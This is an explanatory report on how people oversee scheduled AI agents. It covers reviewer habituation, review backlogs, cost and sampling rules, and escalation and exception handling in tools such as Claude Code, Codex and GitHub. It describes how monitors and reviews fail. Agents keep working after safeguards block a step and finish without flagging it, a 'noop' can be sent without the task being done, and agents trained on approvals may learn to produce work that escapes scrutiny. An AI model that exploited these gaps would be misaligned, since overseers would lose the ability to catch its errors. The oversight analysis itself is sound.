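*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Approvals rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42% in the latest tenth. Many of the other reviews left comments without a verdict. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

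Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and developers may have learned which tasks to give an agent. The researchers acknowledge that they have no measure of the code's quality. Without one, the data can't show whether reviewers approved the code carelessly or because it deserved approval.

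Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors, partly because an agent can take harmful steps, such as deleting a file or exposing private data, and still produce an acceptable result. They want people to also assess what the agent does during the run. That takes attention and knowledge of the task, and they argue that working with agents erodes both because people practise the task less, lose track of the details and rely more on quick impressions. If developers then train agents on those people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed work that gets even less scrutiny.

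The core of this argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. An editor who used to correct the manual herself would have known that the chapter on connection problems mentions the time limit. After a year of approving pull requests, she may have forgotten this, and would then be unlikely to notice a missing correction.

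The evidence supports some parts of the argument better than others. To support the claim that output review misses AI errors, Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, an article on systems that exploit badly specified goals, and a working paper by Passi, one of the three authors. The third interface study is better evidence because its participants were reviewing an agent's finished work, and they accepted 22 wrong results out of 48. The evidence on shortcuts also concerns agents, though it comes from interviews that Passi helped analyse.

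The evidence for declining skill comes mostly from outside agent review, including an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, and experiments from the 1990s on people supervising automated systems. None of the research they describe tested reviewers before and after months of overseeing agents. A decline among these reviewers is plausible because it has turned up in several other kinds of work, but it remains an extrapolation. They also present the training loop only as a possibility.

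There is also little evidence that watching the agent's steps would solve the problem. Participants did worst with the flowchart, the display that focused on those steps. Few of the interviewed developers watched their agents at all. For a job that runs at five in the morning, limiting the agent's permissions is a more practical way to guard against harmful steps than having someone watch.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first point is weaker for a pull request, because the editor can judge the request before it changes anything.

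They argue that better explanations and logs won't be enough, because explanations can mislead and no interface fixes fatigue or a lack of expertise. The third interface study supports the claim that explanations can mislead. They also say that nobody has demonstrated that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, as others expect, and that regulations require oversight now. A model with no harmful goals could still overlook the sentence about half a minute.

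### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewable result contains the change, the evidence for it, a list of what nobody has checked, and a way to undo it. For the week in which programmers renamed an option and raised a time limit, the description of the documentation agent's pull request might read:

This pull request corrects seven passages in the manual. Six now use the new option name, `--type`, and one gives the new time limit of sixty seconds. A link beside each passage leads to the code change that made the old text false, and GitHub's own test results appear below. Links to outside websites have not been checked. Of forty code changes, 38 are marked "no effect on the manual", and no person has reviewed those decisions. The corrections assume that the manual covers only the current version of the program. Undoing them requires reverting this pull request and resetting the last entry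 in "Manual check log"; otherwise, later runs will treat these changes as handled.

Reviewers easily miss details like the assumption about versions. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two of the twelve participants noticed. Participants in the later studies valued the lists of assumptions, and two of them used the lists to find errors. Several also wanted to know when the agent had looked for something without finding it. A reviewer should be able to tell a failed search from evidence that a requirement wasn't met.

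An agent that overlooks a problem will probably also leave it off its list of unchecked items, so the count of code changes and the test results should come from a script and from GitHub, not from the agent. Two participants in the third study became suspicious when the interface listed few or no assumptions. It is reasonable to be suspicious of an empty "not checked" section too.

Reverting the pull request restores the old text, but it does nothing for a customer who has already followed a wrong instruction.

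### Planted errors and other aids

Mitchell and colleagues collect many ways to keep reviewers alert, four of which would suit a weekly job. The research they cite for these four comes largely from other kinds of work, and they don't report testing any of the four on people who review scheduled agents.

The simplest method is to have reviewers record their own view first. Before opening the pull request, the editor would read the titles of the week's forty code changes and note which ones she expects to affect the manual. This guards against anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgment towards it. It also gives her a chance to notice a correction the agent missed. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that interventions like this can reduce overreliance on AI, but they studied AI-assisted decisions, where a person gets a suggestion and chooses an answer. Users may also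 like such systems less.

Planted errors test whether the reviewer is still paying attention. Airport security uses a similar method, with software that inserts images of dangerous objects into X-rays of luggage. The studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite examined this method as a way to measure screeners' performance, so they don't show that it makes reviewers of an agent's work more careful.

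A colleague could test the editor much as the team might test a grader, by adding a false sentence to every fourth pull request from the documentation job, or 13 a year. If the editor caught seven of the 13, her true detection rate could be from about 25% to 81%, so a year of testing couldn't distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. The team also needs a script that blocks the merge while the false sentence is still there, because otherwise customers could see it. Managers may be tempted to use the results in performance reviews. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

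Rotation gives the review to different people in turn. Yu and colleagues also recommend it, though they didn't test it. The older research behind it is on people who monitor automated systems and supervise unmanned vehicles. Long stretches with nothing to do are a bigger problem for them than for someone who reads one pull request a week. A drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer may know the manual less well, but having two experienced editors alternate weeks would mostly avoid this.

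The remaining aid is practice without the agent, in which the editor would occasionally do one week's check by hand before looking at the agent's pull request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such exercises to preserve expertise, but they describe no experiment showing that the exercises keep people good at reviewing agents' work. The exercises would still help the documentation team, because comparing the two sets of corrections would show what the agent had missed. Checking by hand takes much longer than reading a pull request, so once a quarter may be as often as the team can manage.

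## How much of the output must people review?

If ten jobs run every weeknight and each produces three results that take 12 minutes to review, reviewing a night's output takes six hours. If the jobs also run at weekends, ninety results are waiting on Monday, which take 18 hours to review. Few reviewers have that much time to spare. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, the median respondent already spent 6–10 hours a week on code review (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). The ten jobs would add 30 hours a week, even without the weekend runs.

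### When results arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose the reviewer can spare five hours a day. She reads 25 of the 30 results, so the backlog grows by five a day. After four working weeks it reaches 100, and a new result waits four days for review. A summary of overnight test failures is useless by then. The backlog keeps growing until the company adds reviewers, cuts the number of results or lets some through unread.

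Waits become long even before the reviewer runs out of time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output. If ρ is the share of the reviewer's available time that the work takes up, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average, then

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

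If reviews take 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, the average wait for a review to start is 12 minutes when reviews fill half the reviewer's time, 48 minutes at 80%, and nearly four hours at 95%. The formula assumes that results arrive at random, which suits jobs triggered by events. Nightly results arrive all at once, so the last of the thirty waits almost six hours even if the reviewer finishes them all every day.

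Errors that a reviewer misses add to the queue because someone, often the same reviewer, has to repair them later. In an invented example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, including repairs. But task length varies much more with AI, because most tasks need only a half-hour review while 15% come back for correction. As a result, if doing the work by hand would fill less than about 76% of the team's time, tasks wait longer with AI than without it.

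Bartolucci and Vivo also show why a busy reviewer may reasonably check less. Each minute spent on one result delays all the others, so as the queue grows, a result has to look riskier before checking it is worth the delay. In one of their examples, when risky drafts become more common, the level of risk at which the reviewer starts checking rises from about 11% to 33%, so she passes some drafts unread that she would have checked before.

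One remedy is to limit the agent's output to what reviewers have time to check. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the financial data company Bloomberg that makes small improvements to code. The first team to use it wanted about one pull request a day and started each run by hand to control the volume. In three months the agent opened 39 pull requests, and the team merged 32, with a median of just over two hours from opening to closing. Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, created when the agent ran again before anyone had reviewed its previous work. The agent now skips tasks that an open pull request already covers.

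The team also had to control the size of each change. It told the agent to change about ten lines at a time, but the median change was 37 lines and the largest was 168. The team later raised the limit to 100 lines and added a program that rejects anything longer. Demand for such work is also limited. Of 12 Bloomberg engineers who hadn't used the agent, eight said they would review two or three of its pull requests a week.

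### What one company stopped reviewing

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software firm that let its output grow faster than its capacity to review it. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level in early 2025.

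The company had also grown, so its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times the earlier level, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
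| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review. Reviewers did more work, but most of the increase came from approving pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

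Waiting times rose at first, and the company then shortened the average wait by letting more work bypass human reviewers. Among all merged pull requests, the slowest tenth took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the peak. For those that received a written human comment, that threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

Coarse measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the company has relaxed the conditions for merging. Reverts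 don't reflect errors that nobody notices, and errors are more likely to go unnoticed when fewer people read the code. The study also had no data on outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

The researchers call the productivity gain an "upper envelope" because conditions were unusually favourable. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, had many new repositories and pushed hard for adoption. Their main estimate of the gain for a given developer is 1.46 times, after removing changes that affected everyone in the same month. The label applies only to the gain in output, and doesn't mean that other companies could cut review as far without seeing more reverts.

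AI review filled much of the gap, but He and colleagues didn't measure how many errors it caught. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source changes, each with a known bug. The best reviewer found the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people discovered only later. An AI reviewer can therefore catch many errors that people miss, although it also tends to struggle with the harder ones. Detection rates fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The test didn't measure false alarms.

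AI reviewers may not ease the load on human reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, people who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. They may have adopted it because they were struggling, so the survey can't show that it fails to help. Respondents rated checking the work before it reaches a reviewer among the most helpful strategies. For a scheduled job, that means running the tests and the grader first, so that people don't have to review results those checks would reject.

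The human stages also limit how much work gets finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, including autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps did not rise.

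Demirer and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the stages that people still handle, including review. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weight on both, doubling the AI's output while human effort stays the same raises finished output by 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. But they infer the bottleneck from the pattern of outputs and don't measure reviewers' time. Another possible reason for the narrowing is that developers wrote code nobody needed to release. The data also cover mostly public projects, and the company in He and colleagues' study merged most of its extra work, partly by reviewing less of it.

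### When is a review worth its cost?

A review pays for itself when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Suppose a result is wrong with probability p, a reviewer catches a wrong result with probability s, and catching it avoids a loss of L. If nobody reviews the result, the expected loss is pL. A review costs c and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − s)L from the errors it misses. Reviewing is cheaper when c + p(1 − s)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

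p × s × L > c.

Suppose an agent's job has an error rate of 2%, each error loses $2,000, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors. A review then saves 0.02 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $24 on average. If it takes 12 minutes of a reviewer's time at $75 an hour, it costs $15, so it is worth doing. If an error loses only $500, the same review saves $6 on average, which is less than it costs. The 60% is an assumption, though participants in the third interface study caught slightly fewer errors, at 54%.

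*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for data that software extracts from financial documents. The rule implies that a company shouldn't use the same confidence threshold for every field, because a wrong invoice total may cost far more than a misspelled street name. The paper also cautions that reviewers differ in skill and can introduce errors.

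If a reviewer doesn't have time for every result that passes the $15 test, she should start with those that save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when only a fixed number of cases can be reviewed, choosing those with the largest expected saving minimizes cost. If reviews differ in length, she should compare the saving per minute. Three 12-minute reviews worth $24 each are a better use of her time than one 40-minute review worth $60.

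She can also review only part of the output. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI reviewer that could look up the facts in a draft. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each error that escaped lost 10 hours. The reviewer found every planted error with nine lookups, and it found 32% with just one because it tended to pick the suspicious line. On these figures, checking everything saves time when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error, and one lookup saves time from about 1.6%. Even so, the AI reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups. Still, an editor with three minutes would probably do better to check one doubtful number against the code than to skim all seven corrections.

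The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows the size of the loss. An owner can then calculate the loss at which a review breaks even, here $15 ÷ (0.02 × 0.60) = $1,250. She may not know how much a wrong figure in a customer's report would cost, but she may know whether it could plausibly cost more than $1,250. If it could, she should have someone read the report.

For a rare disaster, the rule's answer depends on a probability that the team can only guess. Suppose a result could wipe out customer records at a cost of $5 million. If the chance is one in a million, a review that catches 60% of such errors is worth $3, but if the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $300. The team would need about 30,000 error-free results to rule out the higher figure with 95% confidence. An average loss is also a poor guide for a company that wouldn't survive the first one. It makes more sense to remove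 the agent's permission to delete the records, or to have a person approve the deletion, than to rely on the rule.

If the review comes only after a result has taken effect, L is smaller, because part of the loss can no longer be avoided.

### What a sample can show

A company that can't read every result can read some of them, chosen at random. Each review turns up an error with probability ps, because the result has to be wrong and the reviewer has to notice. The chance that n reviews all turn up nothing is (1 − ps)ⁿ, provided the results are independent of each other. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

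1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

The table shows how many results a team has to review for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of results that are wrong | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches half | Hours for the second reviewer, at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 24 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 120 |

If each result has a 2% chance of containing an error, a reviewer has to check 149 results to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That takes 50 nights for a nightly job that produces three results, and almost three years for a weekly job that produces one. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the weekly job takes nearly six years.

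A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If 5% of a job's results were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still have a 4.6% chance of finding no errors in sixty results. After sixty clean results, the highest error rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is about 4.9%, or 9.7% if the reviewer catches only half of the errors. For a perfect reviewer, dividing three by the number of clean results gives a quick approximation of this limit.

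The formula requires a random sample. Reviewing only the results that a machine has flagged is a good way to find errors but a poor way to estimate how many there are, because it can't show what the machine missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-aid programme. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI didn't flag, raised the number to 27. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions.

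Errors also tend to come in groups. Suppose each night's three results use the same sales table, so a misread table spoils all three. The 149 results from 50 nights then amount to only about 50 separate tests. If the agent misreads the table on 2% of nights, the chance of finding an error is 64% instead of 95%.

The reviewer may also miss the same kind of error every time. For example, she might always notice a broken link and never notice a wrong time limit. If the job makes equal numbers of both, she catches 50% of the errors, but she won't find the wrong time limits however many reviews she does. The calculation misses this because it treats a 50% catch rate as an even chance of noticing each error. Planting errors of both kinds would show which kind she misses.

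After a change to the model, the instructions or the data, past results no longer reliably predict future ones. Sixty clean runs with the old model may be a reason for optimism about the new one, but they can't be added to its record. The change may well improve results. Yang and colleagues, for example, measured a rise in AI reviewers' detection rates within five months. But the team still has to start a new count to find out whether it did.

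### Full review, sampling and log only

Some organizations apply one rule to all code. According to Newman and colleagues, the infrastructure software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code, while the Debian operating system project requires human review of every pull request. A company with several kinds of scheduled job can instead divide its jobs into three tiers.

| Tier | What people read | Suitable jobs |
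|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every result, before it takes effect | New or recently changed jobs; any job whose errors would be costly, permanent or hard to price |
| Sample | A random share, plus flagged results | Jobs with a long record, whose errors are affordable and reversible |
| Log only | Nothing routinely; the records are there if something goes wrong | Jobs whose errors cost less than the time needed to find them |

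If people keep reviewing every result from two of the ten nightly jobs, review one in three results from another five, and only log the results of the other three, they read 11 results a day instead of 30. Reviewing those 11 takes 2 hours and 12 minutes.

A team can use the cost rule to work out how many clean reviews a job needs before it leaves full review. A review costs more than it saves, on average, when p × s, the share of reviews that turn up an error, falls below c ÷ L. The team can count that share directly, without knowing p or s separately. For the job where an error costs $500 and a review costs $15, the threshold is 3%. To be 95% confident that the share is below 3%, the team needs 99 clean reviews in a row, which take 33 nights. If an error costs $2,000 instead, the threshold falls to 0.75% and the team needs 398 clean reviews in a row, which take 133 nights.

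A good job can easily fail such a strict test. A job with a 2% error rate, checked by a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, has only about a 30% chance of getting through 99 reviews without the reviewer finding an error. The team could decide at the start to allow one error and require 157 reviews. It shouldn't keep counting until the record looks good, because a job that gets enough attempts will eventually have a good run by luck.

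Counting only the errors that reviewers find can mislead the team. A reviewer who never notices anything will produce a perfect record, and the rule will correctly indicate that her reviews waste money, even though the job may be full of errors. Before relaxing review, the team therefore needs to plant some errors and check that the reviewer finds a reasonable share. It also needs to confirm that someone can undo a bad result.

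Moving a job from sampled review to log-only calls for more caution, because the team will no longer collect evidence that the job still works. Sorting new issues is a plausible candidate. If a wrong label costs about $2 to fix, 2% of labels are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of those, reviewing a label saves about two cents on average, while even ten seconds of the reviewer's time costs about 21 cents. A job that sends figures to customers doesn't belong in this tier, however good its record is.

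A team should need much less evidence to tighten review than to relax it, because a few weeks of unnecessary reading do much less harm than letting a bad job continue. A job should return to full review after one serious error or a change to its model, instructions or permissions. For ordinary errors, the team can set a limit in advance, such as two in a sample of 30. If reviewers normally find errors in 1% of outputs, about 4% of samples will reach that limit by chance. If the rate rises to 10%, 82% of samples will reach it.

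If a person reviews one result a night, a sample of 30 takes a month to collect. The job also produces sixty results that month that nobody reads, and at an error rate of 10%, about six of them will be wrong. If each error costs $500, those six cost about $3,000, which the owner should weigh against the savings from sampling.

Agreeing on the consequences before anything goes wrong also helps, since the people who depend on a job will be reluctant to slow it down. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes stricter rules for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If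 they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could, and after repeated failures the unit would lose its right to release anything. No laboratory has published results from such audits, but the same escalation could apply to an owner who can't explain what a scheduled job has been doing.

Full review makes sense for the weekly documentation job. Reading every pull request costs $15 a week, or $780 a year. If an error in the manual costs $500, the team would need 99 weeks without an error, almost two years, to justify reviewing only a sample. A new model would probably arrive before then, and the team would have to start counting again.

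## Which exceptions should reach a person, and how are quiet failures noticed?

A reviewer who reads a random third of a job's results will miss about two-thirds of the runs that need her attention, unless something flags them. Some of these runs are easy to recognize because the agent stops or a test fails. In others, the agent works around the problem and the run looks like any other.

### Six kinds of exception

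When an exception occurs and nobody is present, the agent can stop the run, skip the affected item, save a draft that has no effect yet, or ask a person and wait until a deadline. The best choice depends on the exception, as the weekly documentation job shows.

| Exception | Example | Response when nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The agent can't copy the `product` repository | Stop and leave the log unchanged |
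| Refused permission | The network rules block a site that the manual links to | Skip the link and list it as unchecked |
| A check that keeps failing | A code sample still fails after three repairs | Save a draft pull request with the failure at the top |
| Ambiguous instructions | A removed feature has its own chapter | Finish the other corrections and ask the editor |
| Irreversible or costly action | Testing a code sample would start a paid cloud server | Ask and wait; without an answer, leave the sample untested |
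| Unusual pattern across runs | Three weeks in a row with nothing to correct | Finish the run and have a script alert the owner |

Stopping makes sense when a fault would spoil all the work after it. If the agent can't get the code changes, it has nothing to compare the manual with, and because the log stays unchanged, the next run can catch up. Skipping saves more of the work but is easier to overlook. A run that tested 40 of 50 links can produce the same pull request as one that tested all 50, unless the instructions require the agent to list what it skipped.

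Asking takes more human effort than the other responses because someone has to answer. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. Work that depends on the answer has to wait, so the agent should finish the independent work first. In the example, the editor gets her seven corrections on Monday even if she takes until Thursday to decide about the chapter.

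If each of the agent's runs starts without memory of the others, a script that reads the log can detect unusual patterns that the agent can't detect by itself.

### What happens if nobody answers?

A question in a busy Slack channel can go unread for weeks, so the job needs a rule for silence. The documentation agent's message about the removed feature might read:

> This week's code changes remove offline mode, which has its own chapter. Do you want to delete the chapter, or keep it with a note for customers on version 4? The other seven corrections don't depend on this and are ready in the pull request. If nobody answers by noon on Friday, the chapter stays as it is and the question goes to the head of documentation.

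The deadline falls before the next run, and the default is the easiest choice to undo. The agent won't be running on Friday, so a separate script has to forward the question.

On GitHub, owners can put the step that writes to a repository behind protection rules, including required reviewers and wait timers. With a required reviewer, the step doesn't run until someone approves it. A wait timer only delays the step, which then runs unless someone intervenes. Running without approval may be acceptable for labeling an issue, but not for emailing customers.

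Unanswered questions can also disappear. The documentation agent logs the removed feature as "question for the editor", but the next run starts with the changes after it, so no later run will raise the question again. If the question is in a GitHub issue, two optional settings that GitHub describes could close it unanswered. One closes issues after a set number of days, and the other closes a workflow's earlier issues when the workflow opens a new one. Both are useful for reports that go out of date, but a team should leave them off for questions.

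A person's answer to an agent has to be as specific as the agent's question. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the example of a force push, which overwrites a branch's history. In Claude Code's auto mode, replying "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block, because the person has to name the branch. The approval then covers one push, unless the person says it also applies to later ones.

### How products handle exceptions

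In an interactive session, Claude Code's auto mode pauses once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Owners can't change these limits.

Scripts can also start Claude Code with the `-p` option, usually with nobody available to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, when such a run reaches a limit, the blocked action doesn't happen, but the agent keeps working. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an independent guide, describes the earlier behaviour, in which repeated blocks ended the run.

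The change saves work but can make a failure harder to notice. Suppose the last step of a nightly job uploads a report, and the classifier blocks every attempt. The old rule ended the run early, which an owner might notice, but now the agent can finish everything except the upload and end normally. The instructions should therefore require the agent to report any blocked step prominently.

Claude Code's scheduled tasks can instead wait until someone opens the run and answers. Teams that write their own scripts have a similar option. *Auto Mode*, another third-party guide, describes a rule that pauses an unattended session at a particular action so someone can resume it later.

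Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking for clarification, unless its instructions explicitly tell it to ask. An owner who wants the agent to ask about removed features has to say so in the instructions. A stricter mode, `dontAsk`, blocks the agent's question tool altogether.

Codex archives runs with nothing to report instead of leaving them in the Triage inbox, so the definition of a finding determines which runs stay in the inbox. For jobs that return to the same conversation, OpenAI advises owners to specify how the agent should decide whether anything is worth reporting, and when it should stop or ask for input. It makes sense to count a failed action as a finding, because otherwise a run that couldn't read its material might be archived.

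An agent in a GitHub workflow must send a `noop` ("no operation") message with a brief explanation when it has nothing to do. GitHub ignores obvious placeholders such as "test". The agent can also report a missing tool, missing data or an incomplete task. If a run ends with no output, GitHub treats it as a failure and by default opens an issue. GitHub cautions that a `noop` doesn't verify that the agent completed the task. An agent could send one without having read any of the week's forty code changes.

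Microsoft's *Scheduled Tasks* describes an agent that looks after services on Azure, the company's cloud platform. The owner sets each task to Review or Autonomous. The agent investigates and reports on schedule in both modes, but takes actions such as restarting a service or clearing a cache only in Autonomous mode. Because the setting applies to the whole task, an owner who trusts the agent to clear caches but not to restart services would probably need two tasks.

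Kai Zhou at Nuro built a prototype that decided for each action whether to ask a person. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At that rate, an overnight run with 100 actions would produce about ten questions while everyone was asleep. Zhou shelved the prototype when auto mode came out, and the account doesn't include how fast people answered or how often they refused. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses a narrower rule. Its platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails, which are hard to take back.

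### Do agents know when to ask?

Agents still often need help on long tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of its researchers' successful agent tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out uncertain cases.

Researchers may step in to change a preference or save time, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help. It also covers one-off research, whereas the owner of a recurring job can write each answer into the instructions and may never need to give it again.

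An agent running unattended has to recognize when it needs help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this skill on 300 coding and database tasks. They removed information from each task, made it ambiguous or introduced a contradiction, leaving three to five gaps that the agent could resolve only by asking. A simulated colleague answered questions about these gaps and called all other questions irrelevant.

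| Model | Gaps asked about: database / coding | Questions that addressed a gap: database / coding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

With all the information, the models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing parts, they solved between 1% and 39%. The drop is so large partly because a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. One gap may matter less in real jobs, and newer models may do better. Trinh and colleagues also raised a smaller model's success rate by training it to ask better questions, so training can reduce the weakness.

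In one of their side experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Owners who only ask an agent to read a job's instructions and list anything unclear will therefore miss most of the problems. A full trial run on real material is a better test.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and carries out its actions. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the conditions were closer to an unattended run. Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were unclear or missing.

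Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The harness made more difference than the model, mostly because of NullClaw. An owner who wants an agent to ask more often may therefore be able to achieve this by changing the software around the model.

Results also depended on what was missing from the instructions. With complete instructions, agents finished the task within the rules 76.5% of the time. When the goal was missing, that fell to 12.5%. When the rules were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke at least one unstated rule in each one. Agents cannot be expected to obey rules they have never seen, so this result reflects the instructions as much as the agents. But the agents could have asked about restrictions, and they rarely did.

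Huang and colleagues estimated that complete answers to every question would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when rules were missing. Earlier research summarized in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) likewise found that the chance to ask recovers only part of the performance lost to unclear instructions. Owners should focus on writing down prohibitions such as "Never edit `product`", because work done without a needed rule can look complete, while a missing goal often leaves it visibly unfinished.

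### Three real alarms and twenty false ones

Suppose a company has 200 scheduled runs a week, and four of them need a person. Its detector, which could be a grader, a script or the agent's own requests for help, catches 75% of those runs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

Of the 200 runs each week, four need a person. The monitor flags 75% of those four, or three runs, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 196, or about 20. The person on duty therefore gets about 23 alarms a week, of which only 13% are real. Most of the alarms are false because the runs that don't need a person far outnumber those that do.

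The detector is still useful because checking its alarms, at 12 minutes each, takes about four and a half hours a week, compared with 40 hours for reading all 200 results. But a reviewer who finds six or seven false alarms for every real one will be tempted to dismiss alarms at a glance. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses half of the real ones, the company catches 1.5 of its four exceptions instead of three. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts in a session. This reviewer would take just over two weeks to reach 50 alarms, which may be less tiring, but nobody has measured this for scheduled agents.

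When more runs need a person, a larger share of the same detector's alarms will be real. If 40 of the 200 runs needed a person, it would produce 30 real alarms and 16 false ones, so 65% would be real. As owners improve their instructions and exceptions become rarer, a growing share of the alarms will be false, and the owners will need to adjust the detector.

The table compares the detector with three hypothetical alternatives. In the last row, a second check examines only the flagged runs, keeping 90% of the real alarms and removing 80% of the false ones.

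| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Exceptions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 75%, wrongly flags 10% | 3 | 19.6 | 13% | 1 |
| Stricter: catches 50%, wrongly flags 2% | 2 | 3.9 | 34% | 2 |
| Looser: catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 3.8 | 58.8 | 6% | 0.2 |
| First detector plus a second check | 2.7 | 3.9 | 41% | 1.3 |

The stricter setting saves about $250 a week (about 17 alarms at $15 each) but misses one more exception, so it is worth using only if a missed exception costs less than that. The second check saves about $240 and misses 0.3 more exceptions, so it is worth using if a missed exception costs less than about $800 and the check itself is cheap. A job that labels issues can use a strict setting, but one that sends figures to customers probably needs a looser one.

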